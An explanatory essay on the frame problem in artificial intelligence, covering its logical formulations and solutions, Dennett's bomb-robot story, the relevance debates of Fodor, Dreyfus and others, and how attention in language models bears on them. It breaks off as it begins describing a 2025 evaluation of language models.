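# The Frame Problem and Brittleness in AI: Recognition, World Models and the Detection of Anomalies

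## The frame problem in logic and the terms of the debate

In artificial intelligence, the frame problem is the difficulty of representing in formal logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect. Suppose someone paints a red block blue and then carries it from the house to the garden. Anyone told this knows that the block is now blue. A program that reasons by strict deduction from a description of the two actions cannot conclude this, because the description does not rule out the possibility that carrying a block changes its colour.

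John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They were trying to prove in logic that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will end up in conversation, but they could not derive that the person would still have a telephone after opening the phone book. Philosophers later used the name for the wider question of how any reasoner picks out what is relevant to its situation. A version of that question now arises for image classifiers, language models and the software of self-driving cars, which learn from examples instead of being programmed in logic. These systems can do very well on ordinary cases and still fail on unusual ones that people find easy. Researchers disagree about whether they lack something that the logicians were trying to write down.

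### Painting and moving a block

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* sets out the difficulty with one rule for each action:

Paint(x, c) makes Colour(x, c) true.

Move(x, p) makes Position(x, p) true.

In words, an object has colour c after someone paints it that colour, and it is at place p after someone moves it there. Suppose block A starts out red and in the house, and someone performs Paint(A, Blue) and then Move(A, Garden). It follows that A is in the garden, but not that it is still blue. A conclusion follows deductively only if it is true in every imaginable world that fits the premises, and a world in which blocks turn green when someone moves them fits both rules.

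The obvious repair is to add two more rules, called frame axioms:

If Colour(x, c) is true, then it is still true once someone has done Move(x, p).

If Position(x, p) is true, then it is still true once someone has done Paint(x, c).

The proof now works. The block is blue after someone paints it, and by the first frame axiom it is still blue after the move.

Two actions and two properties require few frame axioms. But each pairing of an action with a property it leaves unchanged may need its own axiom, and most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require nearly M × N axioms. For example, 100 actions and 50 properties make 5,000 pairings. If each action changes two properties, 200 pairings are effects and the other 4,800 each need a frame axiom. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the count at about twice the product, because a property can persist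 as true or as false. Their examples of actions that don't affect an object's colour include opening a door and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada.

Writing out all the frame axioms does produce the right conclusions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* notes that people have used the method on quite complex domains. Critics object that it is laborious, slow and implausible. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, observes that nobody lifting a block considers the fact that its distance from the Sun is the same as before. Gryz also points out that frame axioms hold only in a context. Lifting block B off block A normally leaves the top of block C clear, but this axiom is false in a set-up where lifting B makes another block land on C.

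### The law of inertia

Researchers would like to replace 4,800 axioms with a single rule: assume that an action does not change a property unless there is evidence that it does. They call this rule the common sense law of inertia.

Classical logic cannot express the law of inertia because it is monotonic, meaning that extra premises never remove a conclusion. Anyone who adds premises to a proof still has the old ones, so the old proof still stands. But to express the law of inertia, a logic must allow new information to remove a conclusion. Suppose someone moves a blue block into a pot of white paint. If a programmer already has the axiom that moving preserves colour, and adds a rule that moving into white paint turns things white, the program can prove that the block is both blue all over and white all over. To remove the contradiction, the programmer has to write the exception into the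 frame axiom. Moving the block against a freshly sprayed fence or into a bonfire would require further exceptions. The list has no end, and the program has to draw conclusions before anyone has finished it.

So logicians built non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. One of them, Raymond Reiter's default logic, has rules of the form "if A is true, and B is consistent with everything else, conclude B". A single rule pattern then replaces all the frame axioms. It lets us conclude that a fact that holds now will still hold after an action, as long as that is consistent with everything else.

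McCarthy's proposal was circumscription, which McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, presents as a formal rule for "jumping to certain conclusions". The conclusion to jump to is that the only things with some property are the ones that the known facts force to have it. Given only that A, B and C are blocks, circumscription yields that there are no others. Add that D is a block, and that conclusion lapses without any contradiction. To apply this to change, McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, used a predicate for "abnormal". Write AB(f, a, s) when something about doing action a in situation s makes fact f stop holding. The law of inertia then becomes:

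If f holds in s, and AB(f, a, s) is false, then f holds in the situation that results from doing a in s.

The last step is to minimise abnormality. Logicians call a world that fits all the axioms a model, and a model is minimal when no other model has only some of its abnormal cases and no others. Under circumscription, we can conclude whatever is true in all the minimal models. The axioms don't require the block's colour to be abnormal when someone carries it to the garden, so the block stays blue. If someone adds a rule about paint pots, it creates an abnormal case and the colour changes.

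### The Yale shooting problem

Two Yale researchers, Hanks and McDermott (1986), showed in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* that this approach fails on a short example. A person is alive at the start, and someone then loads a gun, waits, and shoots the person. Their axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded, and that a shot from a loaded gun kills and is abnormal with respect to staying alive. They gave no rule for waiting, since nothing is supposed to happen during it, and they added the law of inertia.

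Reasoning forward in time gives the expected result, in which the gun is loaded, stays loaded through the wait, and kills the person when fired. The death is the only abnormal case.

Reasoning backward gives another. If we assume that the shot is normal with respect to staying alive, the person survives, so the gun cannot have been loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded just after the loading, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. This also involves exactly one abnormal case.

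| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended story | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | life ends at the shot |
| Unwanted story | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | the gun unloads during the wait |

Every model has at least one abnormal case, and neither of these two lists contains the other, so both models are minimal. Circumscription therefore yields only the conclusions they share. It follows that the person is alive or dead after the shot, but not which.

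Hanks and McDermott got the same pair of stories when they switched to Reiter's default logic and to McDermott's own non-monotonic system. They discussed Yoav Shoham's remedy of preferring the model whose abnormal cases come as late as possible. This selects the intended story, but it would be the wrong preference if several years passed between the wait and the shot, since one might well doubt that the gun was still loaded. Their deeper complaint was that the conclusions now came entirely from the preference for late abnormalities, and that the elaborate logical axiom encoding it added nothing. That seems fair, because the original hope had been for one general-purpose rule that would minimise the right things in any subject, and this remedy required someone to know about time and guns first.

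A later family of repairs uses causation to rule out the unwanted story, in which the gun unloads for no reason. The philosophy encyclopedia entry on logic-based AI describes a version by Hudson Turner that admits only models where every fact has a cause. A fact that persists from an earlier caused fact also counts as caused. The spontaneous unloading is neither an effect nor a continuation of an earlier fact, so Turner's version excludes the story.

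### Reiter's solution

In 1991 Reiter showed that for a large class of cases ordinary classical logic is enough. Write do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. As Brachman and Levesque present it, each property F gets one successor-state axiom:

F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ P(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))

The symbols ↔, ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "exactly when", "or", "and" and "not". P covers every condition under which an action gives x the property, and N covers every condition under which an action removes it. The formula means that x has the property after an action exactly when the action gave it to x, or x already had it and the action did not remove it.

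For the colour of the block the axiom comes out as follows, with ∃d for "there is some colour d":

Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = Paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c))

After Paint(A, Blue), the part before the "or" is true for blue, so A is blue. Both parts are false for red, so A is no longer red. The next action, Move(A, Garden), is not an act of painting, so the first part is false for blue. But the second part is true, because A was already blue and nobody has painted it another colour, so A is still blue. This requires no axiom about moving and colour. Because the letter a stands for any action, the same line also covers actions involving doors and Prime Ministers. The Yale gun is not a problem either, because if only unloading or firing can stop it being loaded, it stays loaded through the wait.

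The method needs far fewer axioms. For 50 properties and 100 actions, it uses 50 successor-state axioms, plus 100 that state when each action is possible. It must also specify that differently named actions are different, since otherwise Move and Paint could be the same action. Stating this for every pair would take 4,950 more axioms, but these can be written mechanically, and McCarthy had already described how a subroutine that compares names can supply such facts on demand.

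An assumption of completeness replaces the individual frame axioms. Whoever writes the axiom lists the ways a property can change and assumes the list is complete, so if the block's colour changed, someone must have painted it. Equivalently, if nobody painted the block, its colour did not change, which is a single frame axiom covering every action except painting. Andrew Haas had proposed axioms of this kind in 1987. In the example in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, if a robot holds an object in one situation and not in the next, the action in between must have been putting the object down.

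Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls such assumptions implausibly bold, since they require whoever writes the axioms to know every possible cause of a given kind of change. Once there is a paint pot in the garden, for example, the colour axiom above is false. Adding a premise about the pot produces a contradiction, so a person has to rewrite the axiom. Reiter's method also requires that actions have definite outcomes and that relatively few of them can change any given property. Reasoning can still be slow even when the description is short. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor-state axioms with solving the representational side of the frame problem but treats computing what persists, the inferential side, as a separate problem.

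Most researchers nonetheless regard the logical problem as largely solved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "more-or-less solved". Gryz is less convinced, citing a 1996 survey in which Leora Morgenstern concluded that every proposed solution had failed in at least one respect. The two sides are partly judging different problems. Simultaneous actions, chance outcomes and continuous change remain harder to handle than the examples of the block and the gun. But for the problem that McCarthy and Hayes described, the right conclusions now follow, and the number of axioms about change grows with the sum of the numbers of actions and properties rather than their product.

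### Side effects and open-ended conditions

Two related problems came out of the same work. One, the ramification problem, is how to represent the indirect effects of an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic-based AI gives the example of a suitcase with two locks, which is open exactly when both locks are open. If the left lock is already open and someone opens the right one, the direct effect is that the right lock is open, and the indirect effect is that the suitcase is open. The law of inertia alone would imply that the suitcase stays shut.

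Adding a rule that links the two facts may not be enough. Suppose the rule is that a car's engine runs whenever the ignition is on and the battery is not dead, and a driver with a good battery turns the key. In logic, the rule also works in reverse, so if the ignition is on and the engine is not running, the battery is dead. A second outcome is therefore consistent with the rule and the starting facts, in which the engine stays off, as it was before, and the battery dies when the key is turned. A mechanic needs the reversed rule to explain why a car failed to start, but it is useless for predicting what turning the key will do. Turner's causal logic handles this problem with a rule that runs only from cause to effect.

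The qualification problem is the impossibility of listing in advance every condition that could stop an action from working. In McCarthy's example, crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, but however long the list of requirements grows, someone can think of another. Circumscription offers a way around this problem. It starts from the rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and assumes that the only things that prevent it are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand.

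McCarthy tried this on an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. He imagined a dunce who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. Told that there is no bridge, the dunce suggests a helicopter, and on hearing the proper solution he objects that the boat might leak. The puzzle's wording excludes none of this, but ordinary readers never consider it, and in a puzzle they are right not to. If six real people stood on a river bank, McCarthy wrote, the absence of a bridge or a leak would be only a hypothesis, and whether it was a good one would depend on whether all the relevant facts had been taken into account. The logic provides no method for identifying those facts, and this is the gap that the philosophers' relevance problem concerns.

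### Recognisers, world models and anomalies

All these methods assume that somebody writes the knowledge down, and there is a great deal of it. The CYC project, which began in Texas in 1984, planned to enter about 100 million everyday facts by hand, such as that water flows downhill or that nobody can walk through a closed door. Gryz reports that after six years the project had a little over one million. Programs of this period tended to work in microworlds, small closed domains such as a table with a few blocks on it, and their solutions did not scale up.

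The alternative is to let a system learn from examples. A statistical recogniser learns in this way which labels or answers go with which inputs. Given many photographs labelled "dog" or "cat", it adjusts itself until its own labels match the ones given, without anyone writing a definition of a dog. It acquires learned correlations, which are regularities in the training data that it uses to predict, whether or not they reflect what causes what. If most of the dogs in the photographs stand on grass, it comes to treat grass as evidence for "dog".

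If such a system is trained on films of people carrying blocks about, and the blocks keep their colours in the films, it learns to predict that they will. It needs no frame axioms and learns the law of inertia as one more regularity, so the logical frame problem hardly arises. But if none of the films included a paint pot, it is not obvious that anything in the system would lead it to predict a white block.

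A world model is an internal representation of objects, their states and how they change. A system can use it to predict what will happen and to reason about alternatives, such as what would have happened if the pot had been empty. Reiter's axioms, together with a description of the starting situation, form a very small world model built by hand. This model is also a structured representation, because it has explicit parts (this block, that colour, the action of painting) that can be combined in new ways. By these definitions, a world model doesn't have to be built by hand or written in logic. A system could in principle acquire one by training, and much of the dispute is about whether any system has.

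An anomaly is something that conflicts with what is normal or possible in its context. A blue block is normal in a garden but anomalous if it comes out of a pot of white paint still blue, even though the picture of the block may be the same in both cases. This is why the logicians' predicate AB took three arguments, a fact, an action and a situation. McCarthy remarked that every object is abnormal in some way, so calling something "abnormal" is of little use without specifying how. An anomaly need not be rare, and most rare things are not anomalies in any sense that matters. A system that flags whatever it has seldom seen is therefore performing a different task from a person who notices that something is wrong.

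A system is brittle if it performs well on familiar cases but fails sharply on unfamiliar ones that people find easy. The comparison with people is part of the definition because a case that defeats everybody is merely hard. Systems that don't learn can also be brittle. The microworld programs were, and so is an axiom that says moving an object never changes its colour, since it overlooks the case where the object is moved into a pot of paint.

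### Minimal pairs

It is surprisingly hard to tell from a system's answers which of these things it has. If a system is told that someone moved a blue block to the garden and is then asked what colour the block is, the correct answer is "blue". A system with a world model will give that answer, but so will one that always repeats the last colour mentioned.

A minimal pair can separate them. It consists of two test items that differ in one fact, which changes the right answer. In the second item here, the block would go into a pot of white paint, and the system that repeats the last colour it was given before the move would get it wrong. Terry Winograd published a well-known pair in 1972, which Gryz quotes. In the first sentence, the police refuse the students a permit to demonstrate because "they" feared violence, and in the second, because "they" advocated revolution. The grammar is the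 same in both, so readers use what they know about police and students to take "they" as the police in the first and the students in the second.

A correct result means more when items are scored in pairs. A system that always answers "the police" gets half the items right, which may look like partial understanding, but it gets no pair right. A system that guesses at random between two answers has a one in two chance of getting a single item right and a one in four chance of getting a pair right. Its chance of getting ten pairs right is one in four to the tenth power, or about one in a million.

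Getting both halves right shows that the answer depends on the fact that changed, but not how. Texts in which people fear violence may mention the police more often, and texts about advocating revolution may mention students more often, so a system could solve Winograd's pair from those associations alone. A tester can check for this by swapping the roles, so that the students refuse the police a permit because they fear violence. The natural reading is now that the students are afraid, but the association still favours the police. Each variation like this rules out one shortcut, but no finite set rules out all of them, so the evidence for a world model accumulates gradually. Failures also need careful interpretation, because a system may have misread the question or failed to see the pot.

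Davis (2012), in *Commonsense Reasoning*, holds that almost every kind of intelligent task, including high-level vision, requires some commonsense reasoning. If that is right, a recogniser that performs such tasks well has either learned to do some of that reasoning or found a substitute that works on the cases it has encountered. The disputed claim is that it can only have found a substitute, because learned correlations, however many, cannot replace a structured understanding of objects and contexts. On this view, a system that has only correlations will eventually make an error like predicting that a block will still be blue after it goes into a pot of paint.

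## Dennett's robot and the bomb: how to tell what is relevant

The best-known illustration of the relevance problem is a story in *Cognitive Wheels* by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984). A robot called R1 has a spare battery in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key, works out that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory, but it has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

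R1's designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. In the same room, it proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. It has just started to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon when the bomb explodes.

The designers' next model, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

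### What the robots get wrong

R1 has every fact it needs but still fails, which shows that a robot can store a fact without using it when it plans. Moving the bomb is an indirect effect of pulling the wagon, so this is a case of the ramification problem. Dennett connects it with an early planning method in which a program assumes that an action changes only what its definition lists. If the definition of carrying a plate lists only the plate's new location, the program will conclude that a plate of turkey carried to the table has left the turkey in the kitchen.

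The consequences R1D1 draws are all correct. Its failure shows that correct reasoning is useless without some way of choosing what to reason about, because any action has endless consequences and almost none of them matter. Time is also limited, so a robot that would work out the danger only after the bomb had exploded is no better off than R1.

R2D1 can tell which consequences matter, but only by deriving and inspecting each one. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had made the same complaint about logic. Classical logic is monotonic, so adding axioms about relevance removes none of the pointless theorems and only adds more theorems saying that they are pointless. The robot needs to examine the right part of its knowledge while leaving most of it unexamined.

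More accurate knowledge would not have saved any of the robots. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its action. It assigns 0.7864 to the wheels making a noise, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon. Only the last of these matters, but R1D1 can't tell that from the probabilities. Dennett uses the example to separate the relevance problem from the old problem of induction, which asks what we are entitled to believe about the future. R1D1 still blows up even though its beliefs about the future are all justified, which counts against the philosopher James Fetzer's view that the frame problem is just one instance of induction.

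People manage this kind of selection when they make a midnight snack. Someone who goes to the fridge for turkey and mayonnaise doesn't first consider whether the mayonnaise has turned to concrete, or whether somebody has glued the beer glass to the shelf, but either discovery would startle them. Dennett proposes that a snack-making robot should, at a minimum, be surprised by the concrete mayonnaise. To be surprised, it must have expected something else, and to form the right expectation it must use a great deal of information about mayonnaise at the right moment. On this account, a system that cannot find what is relevant will also be poor at detecting anomalies.

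Minsky and Roger Schank tried to supply the expectations in advance by giving programs stereotypes of common situations, which Schank called scripts and Minsky called frames (not to be confused with the frame problem). A program with a kitchen stereotype would assume that the mayonnaise is soft and would check only the features that usually vary. Dennett thought that such programs did well as long as the world matched their stereotypes. When it didn't, he thought, they could not recover and behaved like insects whose fixed routines have misfired. A designer could patch each failure only after it happened. People also rely on stereotypes, but in Dennett's view they can fall back on a deeper understanding, and nobody had a workable idea of how to build it.

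### Sleeping dogs

Some AI researchers protested that the philosophers' wider worries had nothing to do with the frame problem. Lormand cites Drew McDermott, who helped devise the Yale shooting problem, and Patrick Hayes, who had helped name the frame problem. McDermott's practical answer to R1D1's difficulty was what he called the "sleeping dog" strategy. When something happens, the program changes the facts that the event affects and leaves all the others alone, without checking them.

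The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the frame problem illustrates this with a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. The robot updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, but doesn't check the date, the temperature or the colour of the teapot. If its database holds a million facts and two of them change, it makes two edits and does no work on the other 999,998, so it would never spend time on the colour of the walls.

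But if there is a spoon in the cup, and nobody has told the program that a cup's contents move with the cup, it will still record the spoon as being in the cupboard after the cup has moved. R1 made the same mistake with the bomb on the wagon, and a programmer could fix both by adding a rule about containers. Philosophers ask how the robot could ever tell that it had made all the changes it should. Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", seen from an engineer's point of view.

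Giving the robot a list of the relevant consequences of each action would not be enough, because relevance also depends on the robot's purpose. If the robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor was a leading defender of the theory that the mind is a kind of computer, but he came to think that Hamlet's problem marked the theory's limit. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. The part of the mind that judges the lengths evidently has no access to the measurement. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, calls such a process encapsulated and holds that perception is mostly encapsulated. He argues that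 thinking, by contrast, is unencapsulated. It can draw on anything a person knows, and at its best it connects subjects that seemed unrelated, as in scientific discovery.

Fodor later turned this contrast into an argument against the computational theory. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reconstruct it in detail. Put together with the point about thinking, it runs roughly as follows:

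1. Anything a person believes may bear on any question.
2. How much a belief matters depends on the person's other beliefs and plans. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow is a serious complication for someone who means to sail to Chicago, and no complication at all for someone who means to drive.
3. On the classical computational theory, thinking consists of operations on symbols, and these operations respond only to a symbol's syntax, meaning its form and its grammatical role.
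4. The syntax of a symbol is the same wherever the symbol occurs. "No wind tomorrow" is the same expression in the sailing plan and in the driving plan.
5. So operations that respond only to syntax cannot respond to how much a belief matters. Thinking does respond to it, and therefore thinking is not computation of this kind.

Ludwig and Schneider reply that the argument defeats itself, because Fodor's own definitions show one of its premises to be false. The weak point is the move to step 5, which assumes that if the relevant property of a belief is fixed, the belief must complicate every plan by the same amount. But a key has the same shape in every lock and opens only one of them. Similarly, a program can compare "no wind tomorrow" with the rest of a plan, find the symbol for sailing there, and flag a conflict. It uses only the forms of symbols, yet the result differs from one plan to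 the next.

This seems right, and it refutes the claim that computation could never respond to relevance, but it doesn't make the job practical. Someone with a million beliefs would need a million comparisons to check one new belief against the rest, and about 500 billion to check the existing beliefs against each other. Ludwig and Schneider treat how to find the relevant beliefs as a separate question, which is the one R2D1 faces.

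The quantity of information is only part of the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, out of several billion, in a fraction of a second, so a process can be fast even with access to an enormous store. But a person has already decided to look up bananas and mandolins, and the encyclopedia entry on the frame problem identifies that decision as the real mystery.

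### Good enough reasoning

McDermott and others also replied that people don't solve the problem either. Novice chess players, for example, miss consequences that follow from facts in plain view. According to the theory of bounded rationality, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, a reasoner with limited time should use rules of thumb and stop at a good enough answer. A robot that reasoned this way would sometimes blow itself up, just as people sometimes make fatal mistakes.

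Fodor replied that using a rule of thumb still requires deciding where to stop. Saying that people consider only some of what they know does not explain how they come to consider the right part. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, presents this as a dilemma. If the robot picks its rule of thumb to suit the situation, it must already know what matters in that situation. If it uses the same rule everywhere, there is no reason to expect the rule to leave out only what is irrelevant. For example, a rule that stops R1D1 after ten deductions may well stop it before it considers the bomb.

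The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to write the rule down, but it leaves out a third possibility. Evolution or learning may produce a rule that fits the situations a creature encounters by discarding rules that don't, without anyone having worked out what is relevant. Such a rule would not be guaranteed to work, and would be least reliable in situations unlike those that shaped it.

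The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work*, argued that Fodor had set the standard too high. Fodor modeled thinking on scientific discovery, the combined work of many people over thousands of years, and common sense achieves much less. If people rarely find the one distant fact that bears on their problem, a theory of the mind doesn't have to explain how they could find it every time. This weakens step 1 of the argument as a description of everyday thought, but a theory must still explain how the snack-maker, acting alone, stops short at the glued-down glass.

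### Fridgeons

Fodor also attacked the logicians' law of inertia. The usual defence of the law is that most actions leave most things unchanged. Fodor cast doubt on this by defining a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe.

The logic can handle this by stating the effect on fridgeons in one line. Fodor argues that "most things stay the same" is true only if we count properties like colour and position and leave out properties like being a fridgeon, and that there is no principle for deciding which ones to count. The encyclopedia compares this with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green"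 and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.

Replacing logic with learning does not solve the puzzle. Any set of examples fits many generalisations, so a learner has to favour some of them, and this preference is called its inductive bias. People have a strong bias against fridgeons. A machine that learns from examples will have its own biases, which may not match ours.

### Dreyfus's regress and the cricket

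Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, argued that programs cannot even begin to work out what is relevant. To recognise two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised that the picture shows a face. To recognise the face, it must pick out the features that matter, such as the hair, from the shadows and highlights, which requires a wider context in which faces are expected, such as a scene in a home. To recognise that scene, it must treat the people as significant and the clouds as unimportant, which requires a still wider context. If a program can recognise each context only by applying a rule, and can choose the rule only by knowing the context, it faces what Dreyfus called "a regress of contexts".

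According to Wheeler, the regress arises because the program starts from items that have no significance in themselves, such as the brightness of a point in an image. The program needs something else to determine which of them matter. If that is another stored item with no significance of its own, the program needs a further item to determine when it applies.

Dreyfus took his alternative from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. According to Heidegger, people perceive meaningful things directly, rather than starting with bare sensations and adding meaning to them. They hear a motorcycle or a woodpecker, and hearing a pure noise takes special effort. They are always in some situation that matters to them, and a skilled person comes to it ready for what normally turns up there. Dreyfus concluded that the frame problem arises only for a mind built from context-free representations.

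Wheeler is sympathetic but regards this as half an answer, because it does not explain how a physical system could be like that. He looks for an explanation in the robotics of Rodney Brooks, whose robots kept no detailed internal model of their surroundings and instead sensed them repeatedly. Wheeler's favourite example is Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket, which finds a mate by following the male's song. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer the sound, and she turns that way. Two nerve cells link the ears to the legs, and the rate at which their activity fades matches the rhythm of the male's song, so sounds with other rhythms don't move her. The cricket never has to decide that a passing car is irrelevant, because she has no mechanism by which the car could affect her course.

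The same design would not work well in Dennett's room. A robot built to flee from ticking would avoid a wagon carrying a ticking bomb but not one carrying a silent bomb. Dreyfus himself thought Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond to a few fixed features of the world and cannot adapt when the meaning of those features changes.

Wheeler accepts part of this objection. He distinguishes the problem of acting well within one context from the problem of moving between a potentially unlimited number of contexts, and he claims that mechanisms like the cricket's solve only the first. For the second, he looks to systems in which many parts continually alter one another's roles. His example is GasNets, small simulated networks in which virtual chemicals spread and change how the units respond. Researchers had used artificial evolution to design GasNets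 that steered simple robots towards targets, but Wheeler admits that the evidence for anything more ambitious is far from decisive. Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of the brain, in which every new experience slightly changes the whole store of memory.

### Whether trained networks escape

A neural network partly resembles Freeman's picture. It stores what it has learned in a large set of shared numbers, called weights, and each training example can adjust many of them slightly. Nobody writes rules for what is relevant. The network can also avoid Dreyfus's regress because it doesn't have to settle the context before the details. Evidence for a face can raise its estimate that the dots are eyes, while evidence for eyes raises its estimate that there is a face.

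Even so, several philosophers have argued that the problem arises for such networks as well as for programs written in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) for this view. Wheeler adds that most work on networks, like most work on logic, had avoided the problem by staying in restricted worlds where the designers knew in advance everything that could matter.

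In *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, Miracchi (2020) restates the problem for today's field. Her example is the rule that if a colleague invites you to dinner, you should bring a gift. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, in many different wordings, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The same words may not be an invitation if the colleague is a close friend who wants advice on how to invite someone else. A bottle of wine may not be a gift either, since the guest may have bought it to keep. The cases that fall under the rule have no sounds or shapes in common that the other cases lack.

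Miracchi concludes that the rule holds between meanings, which depend on how a person is related to the world, whereas a computation depends only on the internal form of its inputs. A computation can imitate the rule while the surroundings stay within certain limits, but it will be brittle outside them. She compares thinking to the way an animal keeps its temperature steady, through many fallible mechanisms that compensate for one another in a particular body and environment. She therefore asks how computation, body and environment can be organised so that the whole system responds to what is relevant, in place of the old question of how to represent relevance inside a program. She expects progress to come from robots that start with simple abilities and build on them.

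Part of Miracchi's argument is already out of date. She wrote that there was "no hope" of capturing the dinner rule with a formal procedure that connects particular sights and sounds to particular actions. Current language models are formal procedures, and they identify an invitation in almost any wording and can usually tell it from a request for advice about one. Her broader claim is harder to assess, because a model that handles every wording people have tried may still fail on the next. She would predict that it fails in circumstances unlike its training, and that prediction has to be tested case by case.

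### Attention as learned relevance

Language models owe much of this ability to a mechanism called attention, which comes closer than anything in classical AI to a computation of relevance. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. It multiplies this list by three tables of learned numbers to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. Loosely, the query describes what a word needs from other words, the key describes what a word has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. The weight that word i gives to word j is

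w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

and the new representation of word i is the weighted sum of the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ w(i, j) vⱼ

Here qᵢ · kⱼ means multiplying the query of word i by the key of word j, entry by entry, and adding up the results, and d is the number of entries in each list. The exponential function, exp, makes every score positive and stretches the differences between them. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. In a model that generates text, the sums run over word i and the words before it.

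Suppose the text is "bomb on wagon" and the model is processing "wagon". To keep the arithmetic short, let the lists have four entries, so that √d is 2. The query for "wagon" is (2, 1, 0, 1), and the keys are (2, 2, 1, 0) for "bomb", (0, 0, 1, 0) for "on" and (1, 0, 0, 0) for "wagon". Multiplying and adding gives 6, 0 and 2, and halving these gives scores of 3, 0 and 1. The exponentials are about 20.09, 1 and 2.72, which total 23.80, so "bomb" gets a weight of 20.09 / 23.80, or 0.84. Most of the information that flows into the representation of "wagon" now comes from "bomb". If "lamp" replaces "bomb", and its key produces a score of only 1, the weights change as follows:

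| | Score in "bomb on wagon" | Weight | Score in "lamp on wagon" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bomb / lamp | 3 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.42 |
| on | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 |
| wagon | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.42 |

The numbers in this example are invented. In a real model they come from training, which adjusts the tables to improve the model's predictions of the next word. The model also repeats the calculation many times, with different tables, in dozens of successive layers. After the first layer, the queries and keys already reflect the surrounding words.

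The word "on" has the same score in both texts, but its weight is almost four times as large in the second because the weight depends on everything else in the text. This working example answers step 5 of Fodor's argument, since each operation is simple arithmetic and together the operations make each word's influence depend on its context. There is also no regress of contexts, because the same tables apply to every text and the model needs no further rule to select them.

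Attention is a less satisfying answer to R2D1's predicament, because it still examines the irrelevant words. It computes a score for every word and then gives most of them a weight near zero, which is what R2D1 was doing outside the room. Computer chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once make this fast enough to be useful, but the number of comparisons grows much faster than the length of the text. A text of 1,000 words requires about 500,000 comparisons each time the model makes the calculation, and a text of a million words requires about 500 billion. Some designs skip most of the comparisons, but their designers then have to find a way to choose which ones to skip.

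A larger gap is that attention weighs only what is in the text. The phrase "bomb on wagon" doesn't state that objects on a wagon move when the wagon does. To use that fact, the model must draw on what training has stored elsewhere in the network, and the attention formula doesn't guarantee that it will do so when needed. The car wash question, discussed later, also depends on an unstated fact.

As for Hamlet's problem, a model performs a fixed number of layers of calculation for each word, so in that sense it always stops. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can go on for longer, and training shapes when they finish. Training does this using results on past cases, as evolution might have done for people. That doesn't show that the model has considered everything it should have. The weights are learned correlations, and in an unusual situation a word that is usually unimportant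 may be the one that matters.

### A frame problem for 13 language models

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to measure how well language models perform on a task in the spirit of Dennett's story. The model acts as a city guide and is given ten facts about what is happening there, including an old café on the street, a broken-down car, children playing in a square, a building that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains, and mimosa in bloom in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to decide which facts affect the route before suggesting one. The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

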